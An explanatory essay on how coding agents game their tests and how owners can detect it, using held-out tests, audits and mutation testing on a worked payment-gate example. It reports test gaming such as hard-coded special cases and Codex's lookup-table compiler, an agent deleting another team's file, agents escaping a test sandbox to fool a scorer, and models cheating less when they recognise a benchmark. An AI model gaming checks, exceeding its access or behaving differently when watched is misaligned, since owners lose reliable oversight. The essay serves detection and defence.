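The models in *ImpossibleBench* are now more than a year old, and the best current ones cheat far less on published tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Switching from one current model to another may therefore change a team's exposure to cheating more than tenfold.

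Small differences in the ranking mean little. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The company funds its own public tests but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The scenarios also cover more than test gaming. In one, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. A model may fail this way more or less often than it writes special cases for tests, so the 0.8% is weak evidence about how often GPT-6.2 Astra would write the gate with `amount == 12000`.

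A low cheating rate may also partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). On peralice's wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two tie in Gray Swan's ranking. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. Still, the disagreement with Gray Swan's ranking is a reason to treat any single cheating rate as depending on both the model and the test scenarios.

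Nobody has a comparable rate for everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild, the website that published *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering. The complaints are unverified and the number of runs without problems is unknown, so they show only that users believe they have seen agents tamper with tests.

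### Held-out tests and the gap Δ

An owner who has received a finished program needs to know whether that particular program fits only its visible tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues measured this with held-out tests. They gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The visible tests for each task cover its features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features in the way that real use would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The written specification requires everything that the held-out tests check, and a reference program passes both sets. The gap is

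Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Every model scored close to perfect on the visible tests, but the held-out scores varied widely. The 90th percentile of Δ, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), and it doesn't determine whether a program divides neatly into independent parts.

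In the most blatant case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a program that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, so Δ was 97 points. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software directing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it kept the table. A company that has several agents write a payment gate and keeps the one with the best visible score could make the same mistake, even if only one agent games the tests.

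The case studies by Zhao and colleagues don't justify their interpretation of every positive gap as gaming. They reason that a program that really met the specification would pass both sets of tests. Deliberate exploits were rare in the case studies. Much more often, agents had built features that worked separately but shared no information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code had no access to the columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would also expect if the agents were unable to do the harder part.

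Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. Agents were shown tests for combinations of features, which should have closed the gap if they had neglected those combinations only because no visible test covered them. The gap mostly closed on the database task, where Δ fell from 35 points to 9. (That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.) But Δ rose by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly moved on several others. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations were difficult to build.

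Δ therefore reflects both gaming and inability. *EvilGenie* reports a manual check of 14 programs that passed all their visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven gamed the tests, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case.

The agent's motive is irrelevant to whether the owner should accept the transfer gate, since an unapproved €25,000 transfer goes through either way, but it matters for what the owner does next. An agent that misunderstood R3 will probably fix the gate once someone explains the fault. An agent that wrote `amount == 12000` may, when told that a €25,000 test failed, add `amount == 25000`.

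A small Δ is not reassuring by itself either, because it is an average. Suppose 40 held-out tests cover the payment program, and only one checks what happens when the approval service doesn't respond. A gate that pays out in that case fails that test but passes the other 39, so if it passes every visible test, Δ is only 2.5 points. The owner has to look at which tests failed as well as how many.

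The *SpecBench* result closest to a missing safety control comes from Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It was written to pass a public collection of more than 900 test programs, not *SpecBench*'s visible tests, and it passes the whole collection. On *SpecBench* it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that called a function with too many arguments or stored text in a variable meant for numbers. The public collection checks that valid programs run correctly, but never that invalid ones produce an error.

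### What the held-out tests contain

Gabor and colleagues had much less success with held-out tests. They gave agents 154 hard contest problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the test files. They had removed a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also asked language models to judge the finished code.

On sound problems, held-out tests caught all the hard-coding in programs that passed the visible tests, but they added little to what the judge, GPT-5, found. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every visible and held-out test. GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the sound problems and missed no case that the researchers know of. However, there were only 12 confirmed cases in total, and people mainly reviewed programs that an automatic method had already flagged, so gaming that no method flagged would not be counted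 as a miss.

The different results make sense given how each team chose its held-out tests. Gabor and colleagues drew theirs at random from the same pool as the visible ones. A memorised answer fails on a new input from that pool, but a shortcut that works for the whole pool still passes, because the held-out tests omit the same cases as the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues wrote theirs to cover behaviour that the visible tests left out. If the gate's owner has ten tests and none involves a silent approval service, setting three aside at random will not reveal a violation of R3.

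The judge's task was also easier in *EvilGenie* because each solution was a single short file. Gabor and colleagues note that *ImpossibleBench* found much lower detection rates in larger projects.

Held-out tests must also be out of the agent's reach. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and looked for ways to deceive its automatic scorer. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident the following month.

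### Tests written after the code

The agents behind most published benchmark scores never saw the tests that graded them, but many faulty programs still passed those tests. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 successful runs on five benchmarks. An agent read each submission, looked for requirements it might violate, and wrote a new test for each suspected violation. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the submission failed it. A second agent then checked that the task description required the behaviour being tested.

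The audit rejected 1,545 of the runs, or 34.4%, which lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. The rejected share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, which contributed only 28 runs. It was 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose creators wrote their tests from scratch.

Some of the rejected programs had gamed their tests, and others had overlooked a case. One task required compressed data smaller than an earlier version, but the test compared only the lengths. The submitted code cut the data off one byte short of the limit, which passed the test but corrupted the file. In another task, a program had to copy a list's items back into the same list in reverse order. The official tests always used two separate lists, so they didn't expose a bug that overwrote items before the program had read them.

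The 34.4% figure is the share of accepted programs that are faulty, the same type of measure as for the contest programs that Xie and colleagues re-examined. Here we also know how many programs were rejected, so we can estimate the miss rate, which is the share of faulty programs that the tests accepted. The original tests rejected the programs from 4,375 runs. If all of those were faulty, and the audit's verdicts are right, the tests accepted 1,545 of 5,920 faulty programs, or about 26%.

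The verdicts depend partly on how one interprets imprecise task descriptions. Yao and colleagues tried a cheaper method on three of the benchmarks, auditing up to three submissions per task and running the resulting tests on all the others. It caught 72.4% of the programs that the full audit had rejected, at about 15% of the cost. But about half of the programs it rejected had passed the full audit. They attribute this mainly to task descriptions that left the required behaviour unclear.

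When an agent wrote tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, before seeing any submission, those tests caught only 13.4%. Most of the faults depended on how a particular program worked, and nobody had thought to test for them in advance. A tester who designs checks for the transfer gate from R1 alone has no special reason to try €12,001, but one who has seen the number 12000 in the special-cased version would try that amount first.

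## How does mutation testing show whether tests would notice a missing control?

Mutation testing lets a tester find out what a test suite would miss before an agent delivers a faulty gate. The tester takes a correct gate, breaks it on purpose and runs the tests again. Each broken copy, called a mutant, contains one deliberate fault, such as a deleted line. The tests kill the mutant if at least one of them fails. Otherwise it survives, so the same fault could get into the real program without failing any test.

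Real faults are often more complicated than a changed symbol. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) explains why tests that detect changed symbols might also detect these faults. It describes a coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors also, in many cases, uncover much more complex ones. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* (Budd, DeMillo and colleagues) also assumes that the program's author was competent and understood the task well, so a wrong program is at least close to a right one.

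### Breaking the transfer gate

The tester makes the mutants, runs the whole suite on each, counts the kills and then reads the survivors. R2, which says that a token works once and only for the payee it names, depends on the approval service, so the service's code has to be open to mutation too. Suppose it looks like this:

```
function redeem(token, payee):
    # runs as a single step
    if token not in issued or token in used or issued[token] != payee:
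        return "invalid"
    used.add(token)
    return "valid"
```

Here `issued` records the payee for whom a human approved each token. The gate comes with four tests:

1. A €50 transfer with no token returns SENT.
2. A €12,000 transfer with a valid token returns SENT.
3. A €12,000 transfer with no token returns REFUSED.
4. With the approval service down, a €12,000 transfer does not crash the program.

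Together they run every line of both functions, so line coverage is 100%. The tester now makes six mutants.

| Mutant | Breaks | Result with four tests | Extra test that kills it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>` | R1 | Survives | Send exactly €10,000 with no token and expect REFUSED |
| Token check deleted | R1 | Killed by test 3 | None needed |
| Service failure allows payment | R3 | Survives | With the service down, send €12,000 and expect REFUSED and an unchanged bank balance |
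| Token not marked as used | R2 | Survives | Use one token twice and expect REFUSED the second time |
| Payee not compared | R2 | Survives | Attach Anna's token to a payment to Boris and expect REFUSED |
| Refusal not logged | R4 | Survives | Cause a refusal, then look for it in the log |

The usual summary is the mutation score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants made − equivalent mutants)

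An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original. None of these six is equivalent, so all six count, and the four tests score 1/6, or 17%. Adding the five extra tests raises the score to 100%.

Three of the mutants survive because no test tries the case that would expose them: exactly €10,000, a token used twice, or a token issued for somebody else. The other two survive even though a test reaches the fault. In test 4, the R3 mutant pays out €12,000 while the approval service is down, but the test passes because nothing crashes. The other mutant survives because test 3 causes a refusal but never checks the log. Catching these two mutants requires a better oracle, since more inputs would not help.

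How the tests are set up also affects whether they can kill the two mutants of `redeem`. If every test replaces the approval service with a stand-in that returns scripted answers, the real `redeem` never runs, so no number of such tests will kill either mutant.

The share of surviving mutants is the tests' miss rate for this particular set of broken gates. It is 83% with four tests and zero with nine. Neither figure can be used directly in Bayes' rule, because the faults a tester thinks of are not a sample of the faults that agents make.

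### Mutants that are not broken

Suppose the tester adds a seventh mutant, in which `amount >= 10000` becomes `amount > 9999`. Amounts are in whole euros, so both conditions are true for 10,000 and above and false for anything less. No test can kill this mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original program. If the formula included it, the nine tests could score at most 6/7, or 86%.

The mutant is equivalent only while amounts are whole euros. If the owner later allows cents, the original gate sends €9,999.50 without approval, as R1 permits, but the mutant requires a token, so a test with that amount kills it.

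No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs behave identically. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of generated mutants are equivalent to the original program. A suite that scores 90% may therefore already catch every mutant a test could catch, or it may lack the one test for an approval service that doesn't respond. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the surviving mutants.

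### Deleting one refusal at a time

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reports the closest published measurement to the gate example. Hill tested a verifier that checks whether the headline numbers in a bundle of evidence match the files in it. The verifier contained 112 statements that each reject some kind of bad bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time and, each time, ran all 114 tests plus 16 tampered bundles made to prove that the verifier could reject bad evidence. In 75 of the 112 cases, neither the tests nor the tampered bundles detected the change. The tampered bundles alone detected only 10 of the changes.

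Hill had also found, by hand, four ways to fool the verifier. Fixing them added seven refusals, bringing the total to 119. With a tampered bundle added for each of the four, the checks caught 39 of the 119 deletions, but they caught the same number of the original 112 as before. Writing a test for each refusal whose deletion had gone unnoticed raised the number of deletions caught to 112 of 119. A later version caught all 143.

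Part of that improvement follows automatically from writing tests for the survivors, and the study covers one verifier measured by the person who wrote it. The comparison is still useful to anyone who maintains a payment gate, because writing a regression test for each discovered bypass may leave most of the other refusals untested. Adding code can also lower the score. Hill's fell from 100% to 97% when new code added twelve refusals, although the tests still caught every deletion they had caught before. An agent that keeps extending a program could have the same effect.

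One of Hill's early runs wrongly reported that the tests had killed all 119 mutants. Two tests were already failing on the unmodified verifier, so the suite failed on every mutant and the tool counted each failure as a kill. Mutation testing should therefore begin with a check that all the tests pass on the original program. Some established tools won't start otherwise.

### How closely mutants match real faults

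The largest body of evidence on the coupling effect is from Google. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. For each bug, they mutated the lines of the faulty code that the fix later changed, and looked for a mutant that survived the old tests but not the tests added with the fix. They found at least one for 1,043 bugs (70%). A developer who had seen such a mutant when writing the code, and had written a test to kill it, would have had a good chance of catching the bug.

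*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reported a similar figure from an earlier experiment. According to Hill's summary, 73% of 357 real faults were coupled to common types of mutant, and 17% were not coupled to any mutant.

Petrović and colleagues read 50 of the bugs that had no matching mutant. In 27 cases, a stronger or additional type of mutation might have produced one. They could think of no suitable type for the other 23, some of which were mistakes in configuration or higher-level design. They conclude that mutation testing helps to assess whether an algorithm is correctly implemented, but not whether it is the correct algorithm.

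The choice of mutations matters a lot for safety controls. Google's tool did not mutate logging statements, because developers rarely found such mutants useful, and it did not delete `return` statements, because the resulting code often failed to compile or ran forever. These defaults are reasonable for most software, but on the transfer gate they would rule out both the mutant that breaks R4 and the one that disables the control most directly, by deleting `return REFUSED`. An owner who relies on a standard tool should check that it can produce the faults that matter for their controls.

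### A control that nobody wrote

A mutant alters code that exists. If the agent never wrote the control, there is nothing to alter.

The two-line version of the gate contains only `bank.send(payee, amount)` and `return SENT`. The obvious mutants delete the first line or change the second to return REFUSED. A single test that sends €50 to Anna, then checks her balance and the returned value, kills both mutants, so the suite scores 100% on a program with no control. Reaching 100% was harder on the correct gate, which has more lines to break.

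R5, the rule that no other route moves money, has the same problem even when the gate is perfect. Suppose the agent also wrote a refund routine that calls `bank.send` directly. None of the nine tests runs it. If the tester mutates the refund routine as well, the mutant without the `bank.send` call fails the test that customers get their refunds. Killing that mutant raises the score, even though the forbidden route is still in the code.

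Three of the four ways to fool Hill's verifier involved a refusal that could be deleted without any test failing, so mutation testing would have flagged those refusals. The fourth worked because the verifier lacked a necessary refusal. Later, an outside engineer found another kind of bad bundle that the verifier accepted, and Hill reproduced the problem on the version that had scored 143 out of 143. The engineer's proposed fix adds two new refusals.

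Budd and colleagues assumed a programmer who understands the task well and comes close to a correct program. That assumption also fails here. An agent that nobody told about the €10,000 threshold does not understand the task in that sense, however well it writes code, and it may leave out a whole block. Since agents often omit controls that the request doesn't mention, a high mutation score on agent-written code is weak evidence that the controls are there.

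Surviving mutants can still lead a person to an omission nearby. Trail of Bits' *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch* (2025) describes the security company's audit of Arkis, a blockchain finance protocol. Its engineers found that no test failed when they deleted a line that copied a value from a user's command. They investigated and found that the function relied on the user's command instead of validating the amount of tokens transferred. Attackers could have used this flaw to drain the protocol's funds, and line coverage had not revealed it. No mutant represented the missing validation. The surviving mutant showed only that that part of the program was untested, and the engineers had to work out what was wrong with it.

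### Faults taken from the requirement

The tester can instead derive the faults from what the program should do, building a violation of each requirement whether or not the delivered code contains anything to mutate. To break R5, the tester adds a refund routine that calls `bank.send` directly, then runs the suite. All nine tests pass, so the suite has no check for R5. The tester can then write a check that searches the program for calls to `bank.send` outside `transfer`, and confirm that it fails on the added routine. The same check would find a direct call like this in the agent's actual program, but probably not a call made under another name.

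The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did something similar on the healthcare platform. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told them. She had failures recreated to confirm that the corresponding checks failed. A person who can't read the code can direct this kind of work if they can describe the failure.

An outside list helps find violations that nobody on the project has thought of. Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with 84 items from published security guidance and US health-data rules. The checks covered 69 items, and mutating what those checks target would never have revealed the other 15.

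Another option is to mutate a reference implementation, a version known to contain all the controls, and then run the resulting tests on the agent's code. If the nine tests for the transfer gate come from a correct gate, six fail on the two-line version. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents implement long written proposals for changes to large software systems, strengthened its tests this way. It made 1,688 mutants of the reference solutions, and the projects' original tests killed 1,031 of them (61%). Two coding agents then wrote more tests aimed at the surviving mutants, and the combined suite killed 1,620 (96%).

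The second figure is high partly because the agents could see which mutants they had to kill. The first is more informative because it suggests that the tests accompanying real software changes miss a large share of simple faults in them. Each added test had to check an outcome that the proposal specified. The creators rejected tests that depended on the internal names in the reference solution, because such tests would reject correct code that was written differently. For example, a test that looked for a token in the list called `used` would reject a correct gate that kept its records elsewhere.

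### Faults aimed at one concern

Writing faults by hand is slow, and Meta has used a language model to write them for one concern at a time. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Gulati and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called ACH, which starts from a description of the concern, in this case privacy bugs that Meta had found earlier. The model rewrites code to contain a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant if it compiles and passes all the existing tests. The model then judges whether the mutant is equivalent to the original. If it isn't, the model writes a test that should pass on the original and fail on the mutant, and ACH runs the test to confirm this.

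Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes from its Android apps, producing 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. ACH judged 4,660 of them non-equivalent and generated 571 new tests that killed a mutant. Nearly half of the new tests (277) ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a team that judged tests by added coverage would have discarded those 277.

Engineers working on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%. They judged only 36% to be relevant to privacy, and accepted many of the others because those tests covered tricky cases or previously untested code. But ACH found a killing test for only about 12% of the mutants it classified as non-equivalent.

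The model often failed to create a fault. In 93 of 381 mutants that people examined, it had only added a comment, such as one describing a bug in the handling of inactive users. These comments led to errors when the model classified mutants as equivalent to the original code or not. It correctly identified 47% of the equivalent mutants at first, and 96% after a simple program removed the added comments and discarded any mutant identical to the original.

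ACH keeps only tests that pass on the current code, so it protects existing controls against later changes. If a privacy check is already missing, a test that required it would fail, and ACH would discard the test. According to InfoQ (2026), Meta's system now also generates "catching" tests, which are meant to find faults in new or changed code. A person reviews these tests shortly before that code reaches production.

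Xiao, Xu and colleagues (September 2026) chose their faults more strictly in *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, a study of 31 chip designs, each with a stated security objective. For each design, they wrote four mutants that weaken the objective in different ways, such as by leaving out an authorisation step or starting the chip in an unsafe state. They kept a mutant only if permitted inputs could trigger the fault and change the chip's outputs. They also proved formally that it differed from the original design and from the other three mutants. Any of the 124 mutants that the tests fail to catch therefore shows a real gap in the tests.

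A simple non-AI test generator killed 36 of the mutants when its tests ran for 32 steps, 75 at 64 steps and 78 at 128. Going from 64 to 128 steps killed only three more, which suggests that longer sequences of general-purpose inputs would not kill most of the remaining 46. Xiao and colleagues also planned to measure AI-written tests, but they report no result because the rules for writing the tests did not match the rules for running them.

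### Faults aimed at the gaps between tests

A model can also look for behavior that the current tests don't check. Kiele and colleagues gave language models short Python functions with correct solutions and asked for one subtle bug in each. Some prompts also included the function's existing tests and told the model to write a bug that would pass them. A mutant counted as useful if it passed those tests but failed at least one test in a much larger hidden set. The table compares the best model with mutmut, a tool that makes mutants by fixed rules.

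| Source of mutants | Useful mutants, HumanEval functions | Useful mutants, MBPP functions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The percentages make mutmut look worse than it is, because it made almost as many useful mutants as Gemini. On the 164 HumanEval functions, 126 of mutmut's mutants were useful, compared with 144 of Gemini's. But mutmut made 2,841 mutants in total, while Gemini made only one per function. GPT 5.1 Codex Mini, one of the smaller models, generated mutants more slowly than mutmut but took less time per useful mutant on these functions, at 36.6 seconds compared with 54.

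Sixty-five of Gemini's mutants also passed the hidden tests. One researcher examined them and judged that 49 were real bugs that the larger test set had missed, while only nine were equivalent. The functions in this study are very short, so the success rate could be much lower in a large project, where a model has to keep track of many more tests.

This method uses the same skill that lets an agent game its tests. The special-cased gate with `amount == 12000 and token == none` passes all four original tests. A model asked to get past those tests could plausibly write it, and the owner would then know to test other amounts before any agent delivered such a program.

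### Running time and the tests that follow

Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for every mutant. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* gives an example in which a five-minute test suite takes 83 hours to run on 1,000 mutants. Testers can save time by deleting whole lines first. If no test fails when a line is deleted, there is little point in trying subtler changes to it. They can also run only the tests for the component they have changed, then run the full suite on the mutants those tests miss. Google mutates only changed lines that the tests already run, makes one mutant per line, and shows developers at most seven per file.

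Mutants can run in parallel, but each needs its own copy of the project because two faults in one copy would interfere with each other (*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, 2026). Controls tend to be a small part of a program, so mutating only those may not take long. Hill's 143 mutants took less than six minutes on a desktop-class chip.

Agents can now make the mutants, run the tests and inspect the results themselves. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) moved mutation testing from "Trial" to "Adopt" in its guide to software techniques between April and November 2026. It argues that AI-generated tests can easily inflate line coverage without checking much.

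Having an agent write tests for the surviving mutants carries a risk. Trail of Bits warns that an uncritical agent cannot tell whether it is recording a requirement or a bug. Suppose the agent that built the gate wrote `amount > 10000` by mistake. A mutation tool changes this to `>=`, which happens to be the correct condition, and the mutant survives because no test uses exactly €10,000. When told to kill the mutant, the agent adds a test in which €10,000 goes through with no token. The mutation score rises, but the new test passes on the faulty gate and will fail if anyone corrects it. To avoid this, the expected result of each new test has to come from R1, not from what the program currently does.

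## How good are the tests that coding agents write themselves?

An agent that writes `amount > 10000` in the transfer gate may have misread R1 as requiring approval only above €10,000. It will then probably write a test that confirms the error, even without being asked to kill a mutant. This can happen whenever one agent writes both the code and the tests, even if it is not trying to game anything.

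*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) explains why such a test adds so little. A second check improves reliability only if it fails independently of the first. If two checks each miss 20% of broken gates and their misses are unrelated, 4% of broken gates get past both. If both checks rest on the same misreading, they miss the same gates, and 20% still get past. The paper makes this argument about AI reviewers, but it applies equally to an agent's tests of its own code.

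### Tests that agree with faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much existing code influences the tests a model writes. They had five models solve short Python exercises and kept solutions that gave wrong answers, favouring faults that few of the exercises' own tests revealed. A model then wrote tests, either in the conversation containing the faulty code or in a new one with only the task description. A test detected the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

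Tests written after the code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the description alone. All five models showed this difference. Line coverage did not reveal it, since every model averaged at least 95% in both conditions. When a model could see the code, adding the task description raised detection by only about two percentage points, which suggests that the model mostly took its expected results from the code. Both detection rates are low partly because the study used hard faults and small models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

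*TDD-Agent* (2026) describes the same pattern in an agent that revises its code and tests together. In most of the tasks the agent failed, its final code passed its own tests but failed the project's held-out tests. When a test fails, such an agent has to decide whether the code or the test is wrong, and it may change the one that was right.

An error that gets past the agent's tests tends to stay in the code. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in successive stages. In about 95% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents' tests rarely covered earlier stages. Outside feedback helps somewhat. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed, the agents repaired between a tenth and a third of their mistakes in one attempt. Telling them which test had failed raised this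 to between a quarter and a half.

A capable agent can also read the specification correctly and still test too little. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small services five times each from precise requirements. All 15 programs passed the hidden tests. However, when run on 46 faulty versions of the services, the agent's own tests caught only 85.1% of the faults on average. When the same model started a new conversation and wrote tests from the specification and then the code, those tests caught 95.4%. The improvement came from two of the three services.

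In one service, each payment request carried a label that prevented a retry from paying twice. The agent correctly tied the label to the user but never tested this. A faulty version that tied the label to the login session still passed all the agent's tests. A test suite for the transfer gate would have a similar gap if no test used the same token twice.

Tests can also become outdated when requirements change. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) reports a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed without checking the updated behaviour. For example, if the owner lowers the approval threshold from €10,000 to €5,000, tests that use €50 and €12,000 still pass, so no failing test prompts the agent to add one for €7,000.

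### Whether the tests check a result

A test can also check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that five coding agents had made to 2,807 open-source projects. These contained 86,156 patches to test files (a patch is the set of changes to one file). A program searched the added lines for assertions, the statements in a test that compare what happened with what should have happened.

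The program sorted the patches into eight categories. Five are weak: no assertion, only a check that something exists, only true-or-false checks, only checks of which functions the code called, and only a comparison with a stored snapshot of earlier output. Three are strong: comparing a value; checking an error, type or content; and combining at least two strong checks. For the gate, a test that calls `transfer` and checks only that it returned something is weak, while one that requires REFUSED is strong.

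By this measure, 80.2% of the patches were weak. This overstates the problem, because a patch may change a few lines in a file whose assertions are elsewhere. New files are a fairer measure, since the patch contains the whole file. Among them, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for OpenAI Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The agents date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so the 80.2% figure mostly reflects one older product.

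The categories also don't quite match what an owner needs. A good test of R3 might check that the program never called `bank.send`, but the study counts that kind of check as weak. (Counting this category and snapshots as strong changes the total by less than one percentage point.) A test that expects SENT for an unapproved €12,000 transfer counts as strong, even though it expects the wrong result. The study is good evidence that having test files proves little, but it can't show how many assertions were right.

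Project maintainers accepted 72.6% of the pull requests whose tests had only weak assertions and 59.7% of those with the strongest kind. The pull requests with the strongest assertions were much larger, though, and after Banik and colleagues adjusted for size and other differences, strong assertions were associated with somewhat higher odds of acceptance.

### Tests against faults chosen to evade them

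*SWE-Mutation* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) judged tests by running them against faulty programs. Seven models, mostly from 2025, wrote tests for known problems in real projects. Good tests would fail on the original code, pass on the correct fix, and reject mutants, which are faulty versions of the fix.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the mutants, imitating mistakes that models and people commonly make. Several of the types would be dangerous in a payment gate. One changes `>=` to `>`. Another removes a check for missing input. A third changes "and" to "or" in a rule that requires a user to be an administrator and have a valid token, so an administrator gets in without a token. Each mutant had to fail at least one of the project's own tests, to confirm that it was faulty. The researchers then ran ten model-written test suites on the mutants and kept those that the fewest suites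 caught.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. With simple agent software, its tests gave the right verdict on both the original code and the fix for 29.8% of tasks, and killed 63.7% of the mutants. In Claude Code, these figures were 40.4% and 71.7%. Across all seven models with the simple software, the tests killed an average of 39.8% of these mutants, compared with 71.0% of mutants made by fixed rules.

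Much of that difference arises because the researchers selected mutants that model-written tests had missed. The 39.8% is therefore not an estimate of how many ordinary faults such tests catch, but it shows that tests can score respectably on rule-based mutants and still have serious gaps. The true scores may be lower still, because the paper's definition of a kill doesn't say that the tests must first pass on the correct fix. A suite that fails on everything would "kill" every mutant, as in Hill's faulty early run.

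### Comparison with tests written by people

Unlike those two studies, *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) compares an agent's tests with human ones under the same conditions. The agent's tests come from Extractor, a program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote over several weeks under Leith's direction. Only about a fifth of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests followed a direct request for them. Leith applied the same four methods to these tests and to samples from Django and Pandas, two large Python projects whose tests are mainly human-written.

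| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django | Pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when someone undoes the code change they came with | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants killed in the lines that the change touched | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Mutants killed in the code that the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |
| Tests with a critical design flaw | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Undoing a change shows whether a test would detect the return of the old behaviour. This standard is easy to meet when the change introduced a new function, because any test that calls the function then fails. The mutation measures are stricter, and their percentages are low partly because they score each test separately. Even when Leith ran whole suites, Extractor's killed 58.8% of mutants and the suite for a similarly sized part of Django killed 58.3%. A suite that matches human tests therefore still misses about two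 in five of these mutants, though some may be equivalent to the original code.

For the fourth measure, AI agents graded the design of each test, and Leith checked every flaw they rated critical. In one case, a function tried three ways to find a file, starting with an exact match. The test was supposed to prove that the exact match took priority. Leith deleted the exact-match step and the test still passed, because a looser search found the same file.

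"No weaker" here means that, at 95% confidence, Claude's tests are at most 3.3 percentage points worse than Django's on the undo measure and at most 5.9 points worse on mutants in the code that the test runs. Leith found broadly similar results for Claude's tests in two other open-source projects, Quay and AWX. All the tests were in Python, which may be Claude's best language.

*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) also finds that agents can match people, but the results differ widely between products. Claude's tests had a mean mutation score of 75%, compared with 65% for Cursor's, 57% for people's and 55% for Codex's.

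### Why the conclusions differ

The studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages. In Quay, 10.3% of the sampled tests written by Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models had a critical flaw, compared with 3.7% of those written by later models. Banik et al. and Sun et al. both studied agents from before this improvement, so their figures are probably too pessimistic for the best agents of late 2026.

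The more lasting difference is that Leith's undo and mutation measures treat the delivered code as correct and check whether a test fails when that code changes. If an agent misread R1 and wrote a test to match, the test would fail when someone corrected the code, so it would get full credit even though it enforces the mistake.

Konstantinou and colleagues started with code they knew was wrong and checked whether the tests would reveal it. Both results can therefore be right. An agent's tests may protect existing behaviour as well as human tests do, yet rarely reveal that the agent misunderstood the task. It remains unclear how large the second problem is for the strongest current models. Sion and April found no shared misreadings, but their specifications were unusually precise and their agent made no mistakes.

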